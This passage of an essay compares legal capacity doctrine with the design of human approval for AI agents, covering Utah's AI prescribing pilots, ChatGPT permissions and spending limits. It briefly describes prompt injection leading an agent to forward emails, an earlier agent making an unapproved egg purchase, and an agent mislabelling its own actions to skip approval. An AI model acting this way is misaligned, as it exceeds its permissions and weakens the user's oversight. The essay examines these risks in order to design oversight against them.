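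George Key was in a similar position when he changed his will a week after his wife's death, and an English judge rejected the new will. The evidence about the two men differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the court upheld Yarbrough's contract even though he apparently did not know what he owned, which is one of the first things a court asks about a testator. The contract's sensible terms very likely contributed to that result.

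Some judges have said openly that the merits of a decision bear on capacity. In an 1871 Scottish judgment on BAILII, a free case database, the judge said that a court assessing a testator's capacity had to consider whether the will was "rational or silly", though a rational will did not settle the matter. Brucken and colleagues also found that the wisdom of a contract mattered considerably in every case. They mention an injured man who settled for $15,000 on a lawyer's advice. A second lawyer persuaded the court that the man had lacked the capacity to sign, and won him $200,000. But they also quote a Minnesota court's warning that if a bad bargain alone proved incapacity, "the number of incompetents would be legion".

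Meiklejohn agrees that fairness matters but thinks Green overstated its importance. Appeals are a poor sample because people are more likely to appeal when the evidence is close, and judges are most likely to look at the terms for help in those cases. Disputes about someone who was obviously capable or incapable may never have reached an appeal court, or any court. Meiklejohn's own review of reported decisions since 1960 found that fairness was relevant but did not decide the outcome. He also points out that judges can often reach a fair result without bending the test for capacity, for example by finding undue influence.

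The judge in *Kicks* did that with Joyce Smith's gift to her daughter. *Hart* is harder for Green to explain, because the Privy Council upheld the sale even though the New Zealand courts had found its terms unfair.

Green's method also doesn't separate the effect of unfair terms on judges from the effect of incapacity itself. People who cannot understand a transaction are more likely to agree to a bad one, so judges who honestly applied the official test would also find incapacity more often in unfair transactions. Separating the two explanations would require cases with similar evidence about the person's mind but different terms. Green showed that fairness and findings of capacity tend to go together, which is a good reason to be suspicious of judges' stated reasons but does not show that fairness controls the result.

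### The order in which people lose these abilities

A fixed ranking would be more useful if dementia took away people's abilities in the same order. A doctor who found that a woman could no longer make contracts might then safely assume that she could still make a will for some time. In a court that followed Hannen, a doctor who found that she could no longer make a will might safely assume that she could still make contracts for some time.

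The clinical evidence does not support that much confidence. Nguyen, Block and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of the Testamentary Capacity Measure Among Older Adults*, describe the findings on people with mild or moderate impairment as mixed. Some people with mild cognitive impairment may be unable to make a will, while some with moderate impairment may still be able to. They also say existing measures of testamentary capacity are either unavailable to clinicians or not thorough enough.

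This shows that the severity of an impairment is a poor guide to whether someone can make a will. It does not show whether people lose that ability before or after the ability to manage money. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people on both tasks repeatedly as their illness progressed. The result would also depend on the tasks they chose. Wills would appear to require more capacity if they compared a complicated will with paying for groceries, but less, as in the American ranking, if they compared a simple will with selling a business.

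A single patient's abilities can also be very uneven. In January 1950 the psychiatrist Guttmacher examined a 65-year-old woman called Henrietta, who had sold her house three months earlier for $1,500. A house in the same block had recently sold for $3,800. She had a good vocabulary, remembered most of her multiplication tables and could repeat seven digits in order. But she thought it was October, in about 1930 or 1934, and simple arithmetic problems confused her. When asked to remember an address, or a colour and a flower, she could recall only "something about numbers" three minutes later. Guttmacher believed she had lacked the capacity to sell the house. The buyer agreed to cancel the sale, and the house later sold for $4,000.

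Henrietta's ability to recite her tables doesn't show whether she could have said who her relatives were and which of them she wanted to have the house, though it might have convinced a shopkeeper that she was perfectly able to do business.

A person's lifelong experience probably matters too. Guttmacher and Weihofen thought that a woman with senile dementia who had hardly ever done business would be less able to sell a property than someone equally ill who had been buying and selling for fifty years. Mr Justice Hedley relied on the same idea when he said that X had learned a husband's duties from 56 years of marriage. A retired estate agent who never married might remain able to sell a property after losing the capacity to marry.

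## Grading human approval of AI actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or spending money, on a person's behalf. Whoever sets one up has to decide how much human thought each kind of action needs, much as courts do for wills and gifts. The agent saves a person little work if she has to approve everything, but if she approves nothing, she may learn about a bad purchase only when the bill arrives. Regulators and companies have therefore started to grade approval, letting AI systems do some things alone and requiring someone's consent for others.

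### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah. A patient gives informed consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face, and the app can issue a prescription within about 15 minutes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne.

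Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
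3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes closer supervision, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. Before moving to each new stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

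Utah is therefore judging the system by its results. English law rejects this outcome approach for people because they are free to make unwise decisions, but an AI system should not have that freedom when it writes prescriptions.

The target for serious adverse events is easier to meet than it sounds. Even if none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Creams for mild acne seldom cause serious harm whoever chooses them, so the short list of treatments probably protects patients more than the target does.

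The third stage could also miss many errors. Suppose the app issues 300 prescriptions in a month and three are wrong. A 10% sample has only about a 27% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every side effect should catch harmful prescriptions but not useless ones.

Utah has been stricter about psychiatric drugs. In another pilot, an AI system from Legion Health renews existing prescriptions but cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle antipsychotics. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals before they are issued, and must agree with more than 98% of them for the pilot to continue. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they are issued. Renewing a drug is usually a smaller decision than choosing one, but a mistake with a psychiatric drug can do far more harm than a mistake with acne cream.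 Utah seems to have given more weight to the possible harm than to whether the prescription was new.

In the first of these pilots, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions in January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. Both of the other pilots require a higher rate to move to the next stage. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

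In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. State officials answered the letter the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

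That is accurate, but if physicians had to approve every tube of cream indefinitely, the system would save them little time. The objection is stronger if the company later changes the AI. A finding that a person has capacity applies only to the time of the assessment, and 95% agreement in November is weaker evidence about a system the company updates in March.

### Who sets the limits in Utah

Utah's Office of AI Policy cannot authorise a pilot alone. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, and together they can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. For Nolla, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. This government framework does not set general rules for AI agents.

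The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to provide only the services described in its proposal, and requires every party to sign any change to the safety protocol. Its "Capacity" clause requires the company to have the expertise and money to run the system responsibly. The company's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause, so a patient who gets the wrong treatment does not lose her claim by accepting those terms.

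Utah can relax only its own law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises unanswered federal questions, including whether the app is a medical device and whether only a licensed human can write a first prescription.

### Permissions for a personal agent

Utah's physicians approve prescriptions for other people. With a personal agent, the user normally approves actions that affect herself.

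OpenAI's dots are always-on agents that work across the apps a user connects to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users define what a dot can do on its own and can set Custom Rules, and that a separate check takes place before a dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper. The dot looks up the shop's price-match policy unprompted, but starts a refund request only once the user approves.

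ChatGPT's permissions for connected apps make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists three settings that a user may see:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads information from the app or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or be denied.

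The first two are easy to follow, because a user can generally tell whether an action only reads something or changes it. With the third, she has to trust ChatGPT to recognise when it is about to take a risky action.

Reading also carries risks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier agent, warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. An agent allowed to read every email without asking could therefore read one containing instructions to forward the rest. The main protection then has to come when the agent tries to send something.

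At work, someone who uses an AI agent may be relying on a colleague's decision about which actions need human approval. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, agents that employees build in a company's ChatGPT workspace need approval by default for any action that can change something, but the person who builds the agent can alter this default.

In software development, approval can come at the end of a task. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a dot that plans a change to an app, writes the code and tests it, so the user has working changes to review. She does not approve each line as the dot writes it. This is sensible as long as the code stays separate from the version customers use, because she can still discard it.

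Some systems grade purchases by price. A blog post from the company Beeble describes an arrangement for AI purchases on Visa cards in which users set a spending limit, such as $200 per transaction or a monthly total. Users must still approve most purchases with a final tap on their phone after seeing the item, price and seller.

Other actions have been off limits altogether. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's agent to refuse bank transfers, and that the agent would ask before buying something or sending an email. AARP also said that an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, had gone rogue and spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A $200 limit would not have stopped that purchase, but requiring approval for every purchase would have, if the agent had complied.

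### What the approver has to understand

The suggestions that follow are inferences from the capacity cases, which judges decided without AI agents in mind. These suggestions concern the person who approves an AI's action, not the AI.

Setting an agent's permissions resembles appointing an attorney, because the user authorises actions she will not see in advance. Under *Re K*, a donor does not have to be able to do everything her attorney will do. Likewise, a user who knows nothing about tax can reasonably let an agent fill in a tax form. But she should understand which accounts it can reach, what it can do there without asking, and how to stop it.

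Approving one action is more like signing a contract that someone else has drafted. A user who sees the label "high-risk" learns that she should be careful, but not what to be careful about. For each class of action, a better approval system would state the facts she needs to understand before she says yes. For an email, she needs to know who will get it and whether it commits her to anything. For a purchase, the item, the price and the seller may be enough. For a subscription, she also needs to know how long she will be paying and what it costs to cancel.

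Small additions to such a list can matter a great deal, as the partner's consent did in JB's case. A user who approves "send the quarterly figures to Sam" may understand the figures but not know that Sam has moved to a competitor. Showing Sam's full address in the request would give her a chance to notice.

To keep the list short, an approval request should include what will definitely happen and leave out remote possibilities, the line Judge Marston drew in DMM's case. A user signing up for broadband should see the 24 payments, and she may also want to know about the exit fee, since people often move house within two years. She does not need a paragraph about what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt.

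### Share of means, series and reserved acts

A fixed dollar limit doesn't account for how much a user has. A sum of $200 is 0.5% of $40,000 in savings but 20% of $1,000. Nourse's scale in *Re Beaney* suggests setting the limit as a share of what the user has.

This approach calls for caution. The agent would need to know roughly what she owns, which some users would rather not reveal, though they could enter a rough figure or choose their own limit. The share also matters more for gifts than for purchases, since someone who buys a car at a fair price has less cash but owns the car. It doesn't help with harm that isn't financial, such as the harm from an email that insults her employer.

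As with gifts, limits also need to cover a series of small actions. An agent can split payments more easily than a person, and it might do so innocently, for example to stay within a bank's daily transfer limit. It should keep a running total of what it gives away and show that total each time it asks for approval.

An AI agent could also leave certain acts to the user, just as English law bars attorneys from some acts. Giving away a substantial part of the user's savings is an obvious candidate. The agent should also be unable to raise its own spending limit.

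Reserving acts causes less difficulty for most users of AI agents than for donors who rely on attorneys. If an attorney cannot make a gift for a donor with advanced dementia, the gift may never be made unless a court authorises it. A healthy user whose agent refuses a bank transfer can make the transfer herself in a few minutes. A user who is blind or cannot type, and who relies on the agent for nearly everything, faces more difficulty, so she might reasonably want to reserve fewer acts and have someone she trusts confirm the largest ones.

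When a user is vulnerable, the amount at stake and how she normally spends her money are better guides than her status to whether extra approval is needed. A status approach, such as demanding extra approval from everyone over 75, would be a mistake.

Making an action easier to undo may sometimes work better than requiring the user to understand more before approving it. An agent can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, choose a refundable ticket, or schedule a gift for next week. These measures work because nobody has relied on the action yet. Once a seller has delivered the goods or a sister has spent the money, undoing the transaction shifts the loss to someone else, as the Privy Council recognised when it let Hart keep the O'Connor land.

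The law or a contract can also specify in advance who bears such a loss. Beeble reports that Visa's usual fraud protection covers AI agent purchases that the cardholder did not intend to authorise. Someone still has to cover the loss, but the user then has less reason to check every small order.

### A user with $40,000

Suppose a woman rents her flat, pays her living costs from her salary and has $40,000 in savings. Her AI agent proposes four actions. The contract is for a phone at $80 a month, and the gift is for her brother. The last column shows the approval each action would need under the suggestions above.

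| Proposed action | Amount | Share of her savings | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household order | $60 | 0.15% | Covered by a standing permission |
| Two-year phone contract | $1,920 in total | 4.8% | Her specific approval, after seeing the total, the length and the exit fee |
| Gift | $15,000 | 37.5% | She makes the payment herself, after a few days' delay |
| The same gift in twelve parts | $1,250 each | 3.1% to 4.8% each | The same as for the single gift |

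She has already told the agent that it may buy household goods from certain shops. She needs to have understood that general permission, but not the details of each order. If the agent buys the wrong detergent, she can send it back or use it anyway. Perhaps the agent should ask her before placing even a $60 order with an unfamiliar shop that does not accept returns.

A badly designed system could check the phone contract too lightly, because the first payment is only $80 and a rule based on today's charge would treat it much like the household order. The agent should ask about the whole commitment of $1,920. It does not need to ask her to compare every phone on the market, since people of full capacity seldom do that.

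With the gift, she has to understand that the money will not come back and that she will have $25,000 left. She should also be able to consider whether she might lose her job or need the money for something else, and whether anyone else has a claim on it. If her mother is about to need expensive care, the gift may seem quite different than it did when her brother asked.

If the user owned a $400,000 flat instead of renting, the gift would still be 37.5% of her savings but only about 3.4% of her wealth. However, she could not easily spend the flat in an emergency. Master McQuail faced the same choice of figures when she considered Roland Blythe's gift to his daughter. A cautious agent should use the share of savings, because the user would live on her savings if her salary stopped.

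Who suggested the gift also matters. If her brother suggested it and also helped set up her agent, a simple explanation of the payment would not protect her from pressure. If the agent proposed it unprompted, its own explanation is a poor check on the proposal. In either case, she would do well to talk to someone who has nothing to gain, which Joyce Smith apparently never had the chance to do.

The twelve payments show why a series needs its own rule. The first is 3.1% of her savings and the last is 4.8% of what remains. Separately, none seems more serious than the phone contract. A $200 limit would block each payment but also much ordinary spending. A $2,000 limit would block the single gift but allow all twelve payments.

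Suppose instead that the agent adds up her gifts over a year and treats them as one gift once they pass 10% of her starting savings. The first three payments total $3,750, just under the limit. The fourth would bring the total to $5,000, so the agent would stop before making it and ask her about all four together. But if the agent planned twelve payments from the start, it should have asked about the whole $15,000 before the first one, because waiting until the fourth lets it give away $3,750 under a plan she has not seen.

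The 10% limit is arbitrary, and case law does not supply a better figure. Income also matters. If she saves $1,250 a month, her balance stays at $40,000 despite the twelve monthly gifts, and there is less reason to worry about her future. She is still giving away $15,000 that she could have kept, so the agent should tell her the total.

### Ability to understand and actual understanding

Capacity law is an imperfect model for grading approval of AI actions, because capacity depends on whether a person could understand an act if someone explained it. Nearly every adult who uses an agent could understand a $15,000 gift. A user who taps "approve" while crossing the road may have understood nothing about the gift, but her approval would still pass a capacity test.

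The closer comparison is with the requirement of knowledge and approval, under which a testator must actually understand what the will says. Testators often leave the drafting to someone else, as a user leaves the details of an action to her agent. If she approves a payment without reading the name and the agent sends the money to the wrong nephew, the problem is the same as with the solicitor's typing error.

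Jeanne MacDougall's gift of the wrong house shows that a document can differ from what its signer wants. An AI agent could make a similar mistake by choosing the wrong account from a list, and the person approving the action would not see the mistake if the request said only "Approve transfer of property?"

An approve button checks little more than whether the user is happy, and that check was not enough for the certificate provider in *TA v The Public Guardian*. For the largest actions, the agent could instead ask her to type the amount and recipient, or to say how much she will have left. People would find this irritating if it happened often, so the agent should reserve it for cases like the $15,000 gift.

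The user's capacity still helps determine what the agent should tell her, and it becomes the main question if her mind is failing. An ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, but an always-on agent may keep using permissions that the user gave it when she was well, and she may no longer notice what it is doing. Asking her to renew important permissions every year would provide some protection and give a relative or adviser a chance to notice that she no longer remembers granting them.

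### When the agent describes its own actions

A court reviews one act after it has happened, often hearing witnesses over several days. The judgment on Joyce Smith's 2010 gift came in 2014. An AI agent can propose dozens of actions in a few minutes, and someone has to decide whether to approve them before they happen.

Later review works for some actions. The second and third stages of Nolla's pilot use it, and it suits acne cream because a patient can stop using the cream. It suits a confidential email much less well, since nobody can make the recipient forget what it said. The choice between prior approval and later review should therefore depend partly on whether the action can still be corrected after it is taken.

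A more serious difference is that an agent may help decide which tier its own action belongs to. In the capacity cases, judges decide what a person must be able to understand, and neither she nor the other party can lower the threshold by renaming the transaction. An agent that classifies a two-year contract as a "routine purchase" may avoid the approval the contract needs. It might do this by mistake, or because it read a page designed to mislead it.

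In *Dunhill v Burgin*, Lady Hale refused to judge Joanne Dunhill's capacity by the small decision her lawyers had put in front of her. Similarly, a user has not really approved a contract if the agent described it as a free trial and left out the 23 payments that follow.

Tiers are safer if they are based on features that the agent cannot easily redescribe, such as whether the recipient is new, how much money will leave the account and for how many months. A payment system can check these itself. Such rules are crude and would miss a ruinous email that costs nothing to send, so some risks still need to be judged case by case. OpenAI's separate check before a dot acts could help with this if it examines the contract itself, because a check based only on the agent's summary will repeat any errors in the summary.

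### Too many requests

People make few wills, so it is reasonable to ask a testator to concentrate. But suppose an agent asks its user to approve 50 actions a day, and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong. She will see a bad one about every 20 days, after approving roughly 999 that were fine. At 20 seconds each, she will have spent more than five hours on them, and she is unlikely to still be reading carefully.

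The best argument against applying the highest threshold to everything is that asking about minor actions can make approval of major ones less reliable. A request to approve a $60 order causes a short delay, but if it also teaches the user to tap without reading, her approval of the $15,000 gift is weaker evidence that she understood it. Courts have no exact equivalent, because a judge who examines one person's small gift too closely does not reduce another person's ability to understand her will.

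Professional reviewers can lose concentration too. Nolla told readers of ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, so a physician in the pilot may look at 25 prescriptions to find one she would change. The target of 95% agreement makes the problem worse, because a physician who approves everything without looking would get a perfect score. The first stage reduces this risk by having two physicians review each prescription independently. The state could reduce it further by mixing in a few prescriptions it knows are wrong, making sure none reach a patient, and counting how many the physicians catch.
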